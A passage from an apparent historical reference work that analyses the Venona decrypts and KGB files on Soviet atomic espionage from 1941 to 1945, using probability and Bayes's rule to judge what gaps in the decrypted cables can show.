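Periods with no readable atomic telegrams therefore need a different calculation, which asks how many such telegrams the station could have sent without the analysts reading any. Call the share of telegrams they could read *r*. The chance that one telegram stays unread is 1 − *r*, and the chance that *n* telegrams all stay unread is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *n* times. At a rate of 49 per cent, four telegrams all stay unread about 7 times in 100 and five about 3 times in 100. The number at which the chance drops to 5 per cent is

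*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *r*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The rates in the next table are NSA's, but the limits are this reference's own calculation, rounded up to whole messages.

| KGB telegrams to Moscow | Share read | Atomic telegrams needed before the chance of reading none falls below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 1939–1941 | about 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| New York, 1942 | 1.8% | 165 |
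| New York, 1943 | 15% | 19 |
| New York, 1944 | 49% | 5 |
| New York, 1945 | 4.2% | 70 |
| Washington, 1945 | 1.5% | 199 |

The figure for 1942 means that New York could have sent three telegrams a week about the bomb, one in eight of all its messages, and the codebreakers might still have read none of them. It sent at least one, a March 1942 telegram about Clarence Hiskey's "radio-active bomb" that is summarized in Vassiliev's notes. For the years before 1942, the limit is higher than the total number of telegrams the station sent, so the absence of readable atomic messages is no evidence that none were sent. In 1944 such an absence would be evidence, because if New York had telegraphed about a subject even once a month that year, some of those messages would very probably be readable.

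### Why the corrected figures are still rough

The formula assumes that every telegram in a given year had the same chance of being read, and that reading one did not make analysts more likely to read the next. Both assumptions are wrong because the duplicate pad pages turned up in runs.

The effect is large in 1943. If New York spread its telegrams evenly over the year, it sent about 113 a month, and the analysts read less than 1 per cent of those from January to April, 49 per cent of those from May to July, and 6 per cent of those from August to December. The limit of 19 for the whole year then becomes separate limits of about 450, 5 and 49 for the three periods. The first limit is almost as high as the total number of telegrams the station sent in those four months. The analysts read five of perhaps 113 telegrams from August, so the one about QUANTUM represents about 23 atomic telegrams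 rather than seven.

The analysts read New York's cables from May to July 1943 about as well as those from 1944, so these three months are the fairest comparison with 1944 that the cables allow. QUANTUM appears in the June 1943 cables, so the KGB had atomic information from America before Fuchs arrived there. But the comparison covers only three months, and a station could easily go that long with little to report.

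The drop in translated telegrams in 1945 also has more to do with the one-time pads than with how much the spies were reporting. Analysts found duplicate pad pages for 601 of New York's 860 telegrams from 1944, but for only 87 of its 1,199 from 1945. Once they had a match, they translated a similar share from both years, 70 and 59 per cent. Duplicates had nearly run out by the year of the first atomic test, when New York presumably had more to report about the bomb than ever.

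Julius Rosenberg's case shows how the start of a run of readable messages can look like the start of the espionage. NSA found him in 23 messages, dated from 5 May 1944 to 17 January 1945, which is almost exactly the period when New York's telegrams are most readable. In the first of those messages he is already supplying recruits. As NSA's historian remarks, readers of the cables arrive in the middle of his story and do not learn how it began. On 22 May 1944 the New York station referred to secret papers "which were coming in during 1943 and are coming in now". It was writing about technical espionage in general, in which the bomb was one target among several, but the message shows that this work was already under way in 1943.

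Moscow's telegram praising Fuchs, sent in April 1945, also comes from a period with many readable cables. Of the readable telegrams from Moscow to New York, 49 date from March and April 1945 and only two from all of 1944. Moscow could have praised Fuchs several times in 1944 in telegrams that we cannot read, so the April 1945 telegram does not show when Moscow first recognised his value.

Even a perfect count of telegrams would be a weak measure of effort. The telegram of 21 September 1944 counts once, though it covers four subjects: Ruth Greenglass; a Communist dismissed from his job at an ENORMOZ plant; the request for help from the Party; and a man whom the station had decided not to approach. Other telegrams in the set are mainly about cameras. Administrative changes alone could have produced more telegrams about technical subjects, even if the agents were delivering no more than before.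 The Black Vault's list for October 1944 includes a telegram that gave the officers working on technical espionage an independent office, and NSA notes that Moscow allowed their head, Leonid Kvasnikov, to sign his own telegrams from that year.

The number of telegrams is an even poorer guide to the value of the intelligence. The fifty pages that Fuchs handed over in early 1944 went to Moscow on paper, and a telegram mentioning such a delivery counts the same as one about a missed meeting.

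### London, August 1941

The GRU's London telegrams from 1940 and 1941 are partly readable, and one of them is two years older than the August 1943 telegram about QUANTUM. CIA's *Venona Part II Selected Messages 1939 1957* lists it as an interview with Klaus Fuchs, sent from London to Moscow on 10 August 1941, before the Manhattan Project existed and before the United States entered the war. The Black Vault's summary mentions a meeting held by someone with the cover name BARCH, then "FUCHS and probable Atomic Energy Project". The telegram's text is badly broken, but readable fragments refer to sending material to Canada for industrial production and to 1,000 tons of dynamite, apparently as a measure of the bomb's force.

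Fuchs had sought out the Soviets himself. O'Sullivan (2000), in *Das amerikanische Venona-Projekt*, traces his route to the Soviet military attaché in London through Jürgen Kuczynski, a German communist in exile, and Ivan Maisky, the Soviet ambassador. The Independent reported, when British files on the case were opened, that they also describe him as an active agent in 1941, when he was working in Birmingham. Fuchs had therefore begun helping Soviet intelligence some thirty months before his meeting with Gold in February 1944 brought him to the KGB.

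The August 1941 telegram is not among the forty-nine, but it is the strongest single piece of evidence in the cables that atomic espionage began before 1944. It can be read only because the GRU's London traffic happens to be readable for that summer. The same traffic is blank from 1942 to 1944, and New York's telegrams are almost entirely unreadable until May 1943. These failures would produce about the same apparent gap in atomic reporting between August 1941 and the middle of 1943 whether or not the spies were busy.

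In the telegram, an officer reports meeting a scientist who wanted to help and relays what he heard. This does not show that Moscow was already pursuing the bomb in earnest. Moscow could react coolly to such reports. Cook's *Radioactive Leak* describes how Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the reports of British and American atomic research reaching him in 1941 were a ploy to draw the Soviet Union into a costly dead end. A service may hold a report for some time before its leaders decide to commit people and money to getting more.

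The cables are better evidence for when the KGB gained access. In November 1944 the KGB's New York station sent Moscow a telegram giving Hall's age, education and politics because Moscow had not heard of him. It would hardly have done so for a long-standing agent. Greenglass had been at Los Alamos only since August 1944, and Fuchs had not been in America before late 1943. None of these dates depends on how many other telegrams the analysts could read. The KGB did acquire sources inside the American project in 1944, and by the end of the year had three people in or connected with Los Alamos whom it had not had there at the start.

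Moscow did not choose when these sources became available. The British government sent Fuchs to New York, the US Army posted Greenglass to Los Alamos, and Hall volunteered. Their appearance in the cables within ten months of one another is equally compatible with a search for atomic sources that began in 1944 and one that had gone on for years with little success. Moscow's orders to its stations would be better evidence of when the search began, but the codebreakers read very few of its telegrams to New York from before 1945.

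## What Moscow asked for between 1941 and 1945

Vassiliev copied many of the instructions that the codebreakers never read. These instructions, from the first volume of the KGB's ENORMOZ file, make it possible to date four things separately: what Moscow Center told its stations to collect (its tasking), which officers it gave the job to, what its sources could obtain, and what Soviet scientists did with the results. The four developed at different times. Moscow had a competent list of questions by April 1942, a regular source in the British project by January 1943, and papers from inside the American project by February 1944. In October 1945, most of the material it had collected was still almost unused in a Soviet laboratory.

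The sequence is incomplete because Vassiliev copied selectively and saw no GRU files. The KGB had taken each step by the date given below, but may have taken it earlier.

### Questions without a source

On 24 November 1941 a KGB officer in New York, cover name LUKA, telegraphed a story he had heard from a doctor, who had heard it from the chief assistant of Harold Urey, a chemist at Columbia University. According to this account, Urey was in London with two colleagues, working on an enormously powerful explosive, and they were still trying to find a way for an aeroplane to get more than 200 miles away after dropping it. The Center guessed that the explosive was uranium-235 and asked its London station to check with LISZT, whom Vassiliev's margin note identifies as John Cairncross. The station confirmed on 17 December that Urey had come over in November about uranium-235 and gone home, but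 said that LISZT could not discover the purpose of the visit.

At this point Moscow only wanted to know whether a rumour was true. Yet in August 1945 Pavel Fitin, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told his superior Vsevolod Merkulov that the first ENORMOZ materials had come from LISZT at the end of 1941 and included secret documents on the science and on the British government's plans. If so, the KGB had access in London before it asked anyone a detailed question. Vassiliev copied no entry for the delivery, and Fitin was writing nearly four years later, in a report meant to show how much the Soviet project owed to his service.

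The Center made a far more serious request in its telegram to New York of 5 April 1942. It was responding to a report that the chemist Clarence Hiskey was working on a "radio-active bomb". A senior officer in Moscow had passed that report to Leonid Kvasnikov, later the KGB's atomic specialist in New York. The Center wrote that the military use of uranium was "of great interest to us" and set out seven questions, the answers to which would together have revealed much of the Manhattan Project. It asked how the Americans were separating uranium-235, in the laboratory and in the factory; how far research on a bomb had gone; who was working on its shell, and where; what would set it off; how to protect people from radioactivity during production; whether the Germans were really ahead, as Hiskey believed; and what factories had so far done with the laboratory work.

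New York had nobody who could answer Moscow's seven questions. Its only contact with Hiskey was through his friend CHAP, who dined with him and his wife later that month and reported on 24 April that, "following instructions", he had not mentioned the bomb. Hiskey did say that some sixteen universities were now working on the problem. He also thought of getting CHAP a job on the project, then remembered that the FBI checked everyone and that CHAP's university had a record of his communist past. The instruction to CHAP was probably a precaution, since Hiskey had already regretted talking, but it meant that within three weeks of drawing up its list the KGB was keeping its one contact from raising the subject. Vassiliev copied no answer from New York to any of the questions.

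### The order to London

On 28 November 1942 the Center told VADIM, who ran the London station, to take immediate measures to get more material on uranium. The "echelon", meaning the Soviet leadership, was interested and intended to reach a "decision of national importance". The Center wanted VADIM to cover the past year's experiments, the military applications and the building of the plant, and to personally look into the station's resources for the job.

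By then the leadership had already made two decisions. On 28 September 1942 the State Defence Committee, Stalin's war cabinet, had ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume research on nuclear fission, set up a special laboratory, and report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. (The text is in the Wilson Center Digital Archive as *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence* (1942), a title that wrongly calls the committee Ukrainian.) On 27 November, the day before the telegram to London, the same committee ordered the mining of uranium. Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* (2015) dates the Soviet atomic era from that order, because nobody had mined uranium ore in the country before.

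The decision still to come was therefore probably the decree of 11 February 1943, which, according to the September order's editors, created the laboratory soon known as Laboratory No. 2. The feasibility report due in April is another possibility. In either case, the KGB was collecting for a programme the state had already begun, and a deadline prompted the order to London.

London replied the next day that three young British scientists, all secret communists, were leaving for Montreal to work on fission, and VADIM proposed recruiting one of them. On 22 December he proposed recruiting ERIC, who had just written, on his own initiative, a detailed report on the British and American work. ERIC was assistant to Hans von Halban, a physicist in the British project at Cambridge, and could see the material that the Americans sent under an exchange agreement. A KGB officer called GLAN met him on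 24 January 1943, eight weeks after the order. They agreed that ERIC would report every two or three weeks on his own laboratory, other British laboratories, the work in America and Germany, and the people involved.

VADIM had already telegraphed ERIC's particulars to Moscow on 19 December 1941, when EDITH, the agent who knew him, said that recruiting him should be easy. ERIC joined Halban's division the following month. The KGB left him alone for a year, although he was a willing communist with access to British and American papers, and during that year it was asking New York how to detonate the bomb. Vassiliev's notes contain no explanation. VADIM may have lacked permission or officers, or may not have thought the matter urgent.

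KGB records differ on when the work began. Two senior officers told Merkulov in February 1944 that the KGB's "agent cultivation" of ENORMOZ, its effort to find and develop sources, had started at the end of 1941. Fitin's August 1945 report dates the start of "active" cultivation to 1942, but only for the United States. The two dates are compatible if the first refers to the earliest inquiries and the second to attempts at recruitment in America. For Britain, ERIC's case suggests that inquiry turned into recruitment in the winter of 1942–43.

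### One officer in each country

A plan of 11 August 1943 made the atomic bomb "the main priority" of the officers who handled technical intelligence in Britain and the United States, and named GLAN for Britain and Kvasnikov for the United States. The plan did not make the bomb the main task of the stations as a whole, and Kvasnikov also covered other technical subjects. ERIC, in Cambridge, was still the main source on the work in both countries.

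The attempt to reach Hiskey shows what the new priority achieved in America. In October 1943 CHAP reported that Hiskey was moving to Chicago, where he would help direct the work with a budget of 1.5 million dollars and pick his own staff. The Center replied on 28 October that it was essential to place someone at the University of Chicago, and in November it chose HURON, a physicist who already knew Enrico Fermi there. New York wanted to find out first, through the Communist Party, how Hiskey felt about the Soviet Union. In July 1944 it suggested sending either TWAIN or INFORMER. The Center refused both, since INFORMER had other assignments and American agents were watching TWAIN, and told the station to use Rose Olsen (Olson in the American release), the wife of a Communist organiser in Chicago. A year later, after twenty months of instructions had produced no source, the Party contact admitted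 that he had been unable to reach Hiskey through her husband, and the station went back to CHAP.

Moscow also wanted agents near the two secret sites. The papers around the February 1944 report include plans to place group leaders and agents in Knoxville, Tennessee, near the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, and in half a dozen other towns in the region. They include similar plans for the area around "Camp Y" (Los Alamos), near Santa Fe. A Party official was to arrange the Tennessee placements. In February 1945 the Center wrote that it still had no agents at the Tennessee site.

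Klaus Fuchs, who did come to New York, was already a source when the Center took him over from the GRU. It told the station about him in January 1944, and he delivered his first papers the next month. Now the station was asking Moscow for guidance. On 22 March Kvasnikov requested an assessment of each item and any further questions it raised, adding that the GRU had evidently given Fuchs neither direction nor comment. On 8 April the station asked again for a list of questions, because Fuchs was wondering what Moscow made of his work. The part of the Center's 28 July letter that Vassiliev copied is about spelling mistakes. His notes first mention questions for Fuchs in June 1945, when Harry Gold gave Fuchs some. Vassiliev may have skipped earlier ones, but his notes give the impression that the Center had plenty to say about recruitment and little about physics.

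### "Going badly"

The phrase comes from the plan of action that Fitin approved on 5 November 1944, and Moscow had reasons for using it. The Center had sent New York a trained agent and repeated briefings based on what the London station had learned, but since the work began New York had recruited only PERSIAN, who had limited opportunities and did not know whom he was helping. In London, by contrast, ERIC had borrowed a colleague's key to the library of atomic reports that summer. The KGB copied the key, and ERIC then supplied every American report in the latest batch.

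The plan's verdict was nevertheless out of date when Fitin signed it. The plan listed Fuchs among the agents in England, and New York learned only on 16 November that he was at Los Alamos. Theodore Hall had handed over his report on 23 October, according to Sergei Kurnakov, but New York did not telegraph the news for nearly three weeks. David Greenglass gave his consent in December. The American effort was about to succeed in November 1944, chiefly through a volunteer, although a historian with only the plan would conclude that it was failing.

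Moscow still knew little about Los Alamos. On 21 December it sent questions for Greenglass about the layout, power supply and rules of "Camp-2", and about the names, jobs and politics of the people there. These suited Greenglass, a machinist, better than the seven questions of 1942 would have. But the Center also asked him about the work at Los Alamos, which it described as "40 miles from Camp-2", although the two were the same place.

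*Letter from Boris Merkulov (USSR People's Commissar for State Security)*, dated 2 October 1944, would link the autumn's activity to pressure from above, but it is too doubtful to use for dating. In it, Merkulov refers to an instruction from Lavrenti Beria, then head of the secret police, on 29 September, the same day the chief Soviet atomic physicist complained to Beria about the state of the work. The text comes from a book by Jerrold and Leona Schecter, and in it Merkulov also claims that J. Robert Oppenheimer had informed the KGB about the project in 1942, although in February 1944 Merkulov's own officers still listed Oppenheimer only as someone to pursue.

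The KGB's New York station itself acknowledged the shortfall in March 1945. It wanted at least as much good material on the atomic project as it was getting on aircraft and radar, and did not yet have it. In June the KGB tried to meet the scientists in the Soviet Union, at the celebrations for the 220th anniversary of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. It prepared excursions and entertainments where its officers could get to know guests such as Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, but none of them came. Churchill had also forbidden eight British scientists to attend. The Center took the absences as further proof of how much the bomb mattered to the Allies.

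### August 1945

By early summer 1945, Soviet intelligence in America finally had access to the information Moscow wanted. Gold came back from New Mexico in June with papers from Fuchs and Greenglass, and on 4 July New York telegraphed technical details of the first bomb, drawn from largely overlapping reports by Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass. They expected the test on about 10 July. Moscow then heard nothing. On 7 August, the day after the Americans bombed Hiroshima, it asked Kvasnikov whether he had any news of the test. Moscow got its details of the attack from a press conference. On 18 August it asked him again and expressed surprise at his "complete silence".

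Kvasnikov replied on 25 August that the courier sent to Hall was stuck in New Mexico because Hall had postponed their meeting, and that Gold would not see Fuchs until mid-September. Sources at Los Alamos could supply the design of a bomb, but their meetings with couriers were months apart, too infrequent to provide timely news. Three days later the Center wrote that its inquiries "went unanswered", which was no longer true, and that New York had not understood what the leadership expected of it. It blamed the station for an "inexcusable delay" in cultivating Hiskey, but did not mention that it had rejected the two men New York wanted to send to him. It also complained that New York had sent it no atomic leads in 1945.

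In the same month Fitin assured Merkulov that the New York station had a network in "the most important centers of work" that was giving "extremely valuable information". The two statements from headquarters can just about be reconciled if "leads" meant new candidates for recruitment. Their tone differs because Fitin wanted credit from his minister and more effort from his station. The accusations are poor evidence of how well New York was doing, and the details behind them, such as the refusal in July 1944 and the dates of the replies, are much better.

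On 20 August Stalin signed an order creating a Special Committee under Beria to run everything from uranium mines to the production of a bomb (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op*, 1945). Its thirteenth point made Beria responsible for organising foreign intelligence on the subject and put the atomic work of both the KGB and the GRU under him, which dealt with the rivalry Fitin had complained of. Merkulov and the head of the GRU received only that point.

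The KGB's own plan followed in October; it is undated, but is filed between papers of the 3rd and the 19th. Colonel Vasilevsky's 11th department proposed a technical station of two officers in San Francisco, two more officers in Canada, a similar station in France and one of five officers in Germany. It also wanted five physicists and chemists for its own staff, and asked for fifteen young Soviet scientists to be sent to study in Britain, America and France so that the KGB could use them for intelligence. In August 1943 two officers had been mainly responsible for the work abroad, and this plan would have added about eleven. It is the first plan in Vassiliev's notes to treat scientific training as something the KGB's own staff needed.

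While the plan was growing, Moscow was also suspending contact with its sources. On 8 September, after learning that British and American counterintelligence was tightening security around atomic research, it ordered a pause of two or three months in meetings with Gold and the two London sources. It then made exceptions, and Gold met Fuchs on 19 September. But on 27 October, after FBI agents had detained HURON, Moscow suspended contact with Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass, Gold and Julius Rosenberg. This group included its best sources on the bomb, and the suspension came when tasking and staffing were at their highest.

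### Three thousand pages

Vasilevsky's officers also admitted in the October plan that Laboratory No. 2 held up to 3,000 pages of top secret atomic material from the KGB alone, and that this had "barely been used to this day". That was about sixty times the length of Fuchs's big delivery of March 1944, which came to fifty pages. The department wanted Beria to get the papers organised, translated and "depersonalized", which presumably meant removing anything that could identify a source. It also wanted proper evaluations from the scientists and a general assignment listing what they most needed, country by country. The KGB had by then been collecting material for nearly four years, and New York had requested the same things in the spring of 1944.

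Some of the "barely used" material had been read. In a letter of 22 March 1943, Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who ran the laboratory, took up a suggestion that the products of a uranium reactor might serve in a bomb instead of uranium-235. After rereading American papers on the elements heavier than uranium, he saw a new direction for the whole problem. One well-placed reader could learn a great deal from a few pages, but the programme did not have enough translators, engineers and scientists with access to the material to turn thousands of pages into experiments and factory designs.

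Early records show that the Soviet atomic project had little equipment, material or staff. The order of September 1942 required a small plant for separating uranium-235 by 1 January 1943 and enough uranium-235 for experiments by 1 March. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Report of Secretariat of Council of People’s Commissars of USSR* (1943), a progress report from no later than 11 February, the plant existed only as a design and the March deadline could not be met. A centrifuge design due in October had not reached the factory until mid-December. Two government departments had not supplied metals, and a third had not supplied two lathes, because the Academy had never sent in the request forms. On 1 April, when the feasibility report was due, Kurchatov was trying to get one physicist, a junior lieutenant in Uzbekistan, released from the army (Kurchatov, 1943, *Note of I.Kurchatov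 for M. Pervukhin, 'About Necessity to Demobilize V.M. Kelman'*). Fritz Lange, who led the centrifuge work, had no staff.

Things improved, but on 29 September 1944, after reports of a "colossal development" abroad, Kurchatov told Beria that the position was still "completely unsatisfactory" (Kurchatov, 1944, *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*).

Fitin makes the same complaint in his memorandum of 11 August 1943, saying that the laboratory was "still in its organizational stage". He also claims that the government founded it at the KGB's request, which is hard to check. A listing by Russia's Presidential Library dates a note from Beria to Stalin, on whether to pursue the military use of uranium, to early October 1942, about a week after the government ordered the laboratory. Beria may have lobbied earlier, but the KGB was not a neutral source on who started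 the project.

The year on the memorandum may be wrong. The memorandum is on pages 192 and 193 of the file, between letters of 28 August and 7 September 1944, while the plan that bears the same date is on page 93, among other papers of 1943. Either someone placed a copy with the later correspondence, perhaps because the dispute with the GRU had come up again, or the year should read 1944. The contents fit 1943 rather better. A laboratory founded in February 1943 could well have been organising itself that August. Fitin was also asking for the GRU's atomic agents, and the KGB already had one of them, Fuchs, by January 1944. If the year should be 1944, his criticism of the laboratory is much more damaging, since the laboratory would have had eighteen months to get started. Kurchatov's letter supports the same point without this dating problem, because its text looks back on "1943-44".

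### Three ways to read the sequence

Historians could explain this record in three ways. Moscow may have wanted the bomb's secrets from early on but lacked people who could get them. It may have raised its demands as it learned how valuable the project was. Or its leaders may have kept their commitment small until the Americans used the bomb. Comparing the four measures shows which parts of the record each explanation fits.

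| Period | Tasking | Officers | Access | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1941 | Check a rumour | No special assignment in the notes | British documents from LISZT, by Fitin's later account | A starting point for Soviet work, by the same account |
| April 1942 | Seven questions to New York | Kvasnikov, in Moscow | Hiskey, through CHAP | No laboratory yet |
| November 1942 to January 1943 | Urgent order to London | VADIM in person | ERIC, with American reports | Small laboratory under Kurchatov |
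| August 1943 | Main task of technical intelligence | One named officer per country | ERIC still the main source | Kurchatov has drawn on some reports |
| 1944 | Plans for Tennessee and New Mexico | No increase in the notes | Fuchs from February, Hall and Greenglass by December | "Completely unsatisfactory" |
| Autumn 1945 | "Forefront" of KGB work | Own department, about eleven new posts proposed | Moscow suspends its best American sources | 3,000 pages "barely" used |

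The argument that Moscow wanted information on the bomb early but gained access to it late is based on the seven questions. Moscow asked them almost two years before any KGB source in America handed over a document on the bomb, and its failures in Chicago and Tennessee show how hard it was to buy, persuade or place a source on orders from Moscow. This explanation is largely right for the United States but not for Britain, where ERIC, who was in Cambridge and could read the American reports, was available for a year before anyone approached him. If the KGB had badly wanted the answers in April 1942, it would have asked him.

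Moscow's orders escalated over twenty-one months from a rumour to a list, then to an urgent order, and then to the main task of technical intelligence. *Bomb geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, gives the usual explanation that the Kremlin concluded from secret reports of British and American work that a bomb was nearer than it had assumed, and so turned its attention to its own physicists. Cook describes Beria's early suspicion that the reports were a trap, which fits a leadership that needed persuading. But learning about the bomb's value cannot fully explain the order to London in November 1942, because Vassiliev copied no important new report between CHAP's in April and that order. As far as the records show, the Soviet government had started a programme in between and needed something to base its next decision on.

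The evidence of a limited commitment comes more from the bomb programme than from the KGB. The Nuclear Museum, an American history site, calls the wartime Soviet effort "puny" beside the Manhattan Project and puts it at about twenty physicists. Military Review, a popular military website and a weaker authority than the archival papers, reports a proposal of May 1944 for a uranium council under Beria, with Kurchatov as a member, to oversee the daily work. If that is accurate, Stalin had the outline of the Special Committee for fifteen months before adopting it two weeks after Hiroshima. Kurchatov, who had once apologised for writing to Beria, took notes at a meeting with Stalin himself on 25 January 1946, according to the title of Kurchatov (1946) in *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*.

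Moscow's commitment was limited, but it was not indifferent. The government ordered the research and the mining in the autumn of 1942, when the German army was fighting in Stalingrad and Soviet industry had little to spare. The country could use spies before it could build separation plants, and the KGB collected far more than the laboratory could absorb. Limited commitment therefore explains the staffing and the unread papers, while the orders to the stations escalated, with a sharp increase in November 1942.

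That step is the best evidence in the file of when Moscow began to pursue the bomb in earnest, if "in earnest" means that it both asked and acted. It came a little over fourteen months before Fuchs first met Gold, so Moscow's interest predates the 1944 rise in New York's atomic telegrams.

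## San Francisco: two kinds of silence in the cables

On 7 December 1942, nine days after Moscow ordered its London station to get more material on uranium, the KGB's chief in San Francisco, Grigory Kheifets (cover name CHARON), suggested a way to reach the American project from the west coast. He telegraphed that Al. Marshak, a geneticist at the University of California, might be of interest. Marshak had professional ties to J. Robert Oppenheimer and to Ernest Lawrence's laboratory, and supposedly knew about work on the cyclotron, a machine for accelerating atomic particles. Vassiliev also copied Moscow's answer of 25 January 1943. The Center was interested in Marshak, though it could not confirm his belief that he was related to the Soviet writer of the same name. In the same answer, the Center mentioned that the GRU had been pursuing Oppenheimer since June 1942.

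None of this appears in the decrypted cables. In its public brochure, NSA finds only one obvious reference to atomic espionage in all the San Francisco messages, and it dates from 27 November 1945. The codebreakers read nothing that the station sent before 20 October 1943, so the decrypts could not show any atomic work from that period. They read a good deal from 1944 on, so the scarcity of references in those years probably means that the station had little atomic work to report.

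### Some 360 unread telegrams

The KGB opened or reopened its San Francisco station in December 1941, and Kheifets ran it until the summer of 1944 under cover as Soviet vice-consul. NSA estimates that the station sent about 125 messages in 1941 and 1942, only two or three of them in 1941, and the codebreakers solved none from either year.

The gap continues well into 1943. The first message in Wilson Center's *San Francisco KGB Station – Moscow Center Cables, 1943-46* (2010) dates from 20 October 1943 and concerns Soviet employees in Portland and Seattle. Kheifets numbered it 236 in the station's own series. The numbering seems to have restarted each year, because he had reached 263 by 9 November 1943, while his successor was only at about 250 in late September 1945. If so, Kheifets sent some 235 telegrams in 1943 before the first one that anybody has read, which brings the total to about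 360. On 1 November he referred Moscow to three of the missing telegrams, nos. 188, 205 and 226, for information from a censor he wanted to recruit.

Kheifets's proposal about Marshak falls into this gap, as does anything he sent in reply to Moscow's answer. Vassiliev copied nothing about what came of the idea, so his notes show the station looking for a way into Lawrence's laboratory but don't show whether it found one. The GRU's pursuit of Oppenheimer might not have appeared in the KGB's telegrams even if all of them had been readable.

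Independent confirmation is thin. NSA writes that sources other than Venona confirm atomic espionage in 1942 and 1943, but does not name them. Vassiliev's notes include part of an FBI memorandum of 10 May 1943, which the KGB obtained in October 1945 through its agent Judith Coplon, cover name SIMA. It describes wiretaps of Oppenheimer and of Haakon Chevalier, another professor in Berkeley, and lists three calls that Oppenheimer made in August 1941 to a doctor, Thomas Addis. The FBI suspected both professors of belonging to the Communist Party. The memorandum shows that the FBI was watching the people around Oppenheimer before Kheifets took an interest in them, but the part that Vassiliev copied does not mention a Soviet officer or the bomb.

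The better evidence of activity comes from the KGB itself. In the memorandum dated 11 August 1943, Pavel Fitin complained about duplicated work and named Oppenheimer, "in San Francisco", as one of the scientists whom both services were pursuing. This also slightly supports the year on the memorandum, because according to the KGB's later account, nobody on the west coast was working on the bomb in August 1944.

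### What the station did report

NSA counts 226 translated messages from San Francisco to Moscow: 24 from 1943, 96 from 1944, 82 from 1945 and 24 from 1946. The codebreakers matched telegrams from Moscow to San Francisco only for late 1944, and translated 27 of them.

Several dozen of the station's messages are about finding sailors who had deserted from Soviet merchant ships, or about sailors who had died. But Kheifets also collected technical secrets and reported them to Moscow. In October 1943 he reported five films of material on an experimental fighter, the XP-58, from Jones Orin York, an agent in the aviation industry. In March 1944 he had a description of a new version of the B-25 bomber. On 25 May he reported that a source with the cover name SEDAR ("cedar") had handed over a full technical description, apparently of radar equipment, and was testing a radar-guided glider bomb.

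These telegrams make the silence about the bomb more informative, because they show that the station used the telegraph for this kind of business and that the codebreakers could read enough of it to recognise the subject. If the station had had a source in Lawrence's laboratory, it would presumably have telegraphed about his payments, meetings and deliveries too.

The one exception, the telegram of 27 November 1945, came more than three months after Hiroshima. It concerns an unidentified man, ERNEST, and the official American account of the bomb project, which the physicist Henry Smyth had published that summer. ERNEST said the book left out how much uranium the plants processed and he could supply the information at any time. His Soviet contact, Andrei Orlov, allowed him to meet people who had worked with Smyth, among them Morris Perelman, an engineer at Los Alamos. ERNEST was offering to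 spy, but the readable text of the telegram does not record that he delivered anything.

In another telegram about the bomb, dated 13 November 1945, the sender passed on a dock worker's information about uranium deposits, apparently in Nevada, Utah and Arizona, and asked whether Moscow wanted more. He also mentioned Oppenheimer, his brother Frank and Lawrence, and reported that American counterintelligence was watching scientists who had worked on atomic research. NSA's brochure seems to leave out this telegram, although the agency had included it among the forty-nine atomic translations of July 1995, probably because it was not a KGB message. The sender signed as Vavilov, the consul-general's real name, and one of the forty-nine was a diplomatic telegram.

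### How much silence can prove

Silence is evidence of inactivity only in so far as activity would have left something to read. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Call *p* the probability, before looking at the cables, that the station was doing atomic work in some period, and *s* the chance that such work would have produced at least one recognisable message among those the codebreakers read. An inactive station is always silent, while an active one is silent with probability 1 − *s*. After finding no such message, the probability that the station was active is

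*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose a historian starts with an even chance. Before 20 October 1943, *s* is zero because there are no readable messages. From January 1944 to September 1945, a reasonable guess for *s* is 0.8. If the codebreakers had read messages about the bomb at the rate they read New York's 1944 telegrams, they would have had a 74 per cent chance of reading at least one of two such messages, and an 87 per cent chance of reading at least one of three.

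| | Before 20 October 1943 | January 1944 to September 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that atomic work would show (*s*) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Probability of atomic work before looking | 50% | 50% |
| Probability after finding none in the cables | 50% | 17% |

The historian learns nothing from silence in the earlier period and should rely on other evidence, such as Kheifets's proposal about Marshak. The same silence in the later period reduces the probability by two-thirds.

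The result depends on both guesses. If the station sent its atomic reports mainly by courier, *s* might be only 0.5, and the probability of activity would stay at 33 per cent. One of the many gaps could also contain a reference to the bomb. A March 1944 telegram about a potential source, an engineer, is missing about 250 code groups. The KGB's Los Angeles office was a separate possible channel, and its traffic, though small, is entirely unreadable.

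There was also good reason to expect activity. In February 1944 two senior officers recommended to Vsevolod Merkulov, the head of the KGB, that it begin "actively cultivating" Oppenheimer, and they had approval to recruit his brother. A historian who knew this might start at 80 per cent instead of 50. The silence would then lower the figure only to 44 per cent, so the cables alone could not settle the matter for that historian.

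### "No work in the western USA"

The KGB's plan of autumn 1945 contains information missing from the cables. In it, Colonel Vasilevsky's department wrote that it had done "no work in the western USA" on the bomb since the start of 1944 because it had no officers there it could trust with the task. The department considered the region important and singled out Lawrence's work at the University of California and the plant at Hanford, in Washington state.

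They overstated their case, however. They wrote that the KGB had done no work in San Francisco on the XY line, its term for scientific and technical intelligence, since the start of 1944. Kheifets's telegrams about bombers and radar show that such work continued until at least late May. Perhaps they meant that the station had no XY specialist, since Kheifets was its general chief. They also had a motive to exaggerate, because they were asking for two new posts there.

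The statement about the bomb is more credible because it agrees with the station's telegrams, which Vasilevsky's officers had no reason to think outsiders would read. To allow for the motive, we can assume that the officers were only four times as likely to write the statement if the station had been idle as if it had not. The first historian's estimate, which was 17 per cent after reading the cables, would then fall to about 5 per cent, and the second's would fall from 44 to about 17 per cent.

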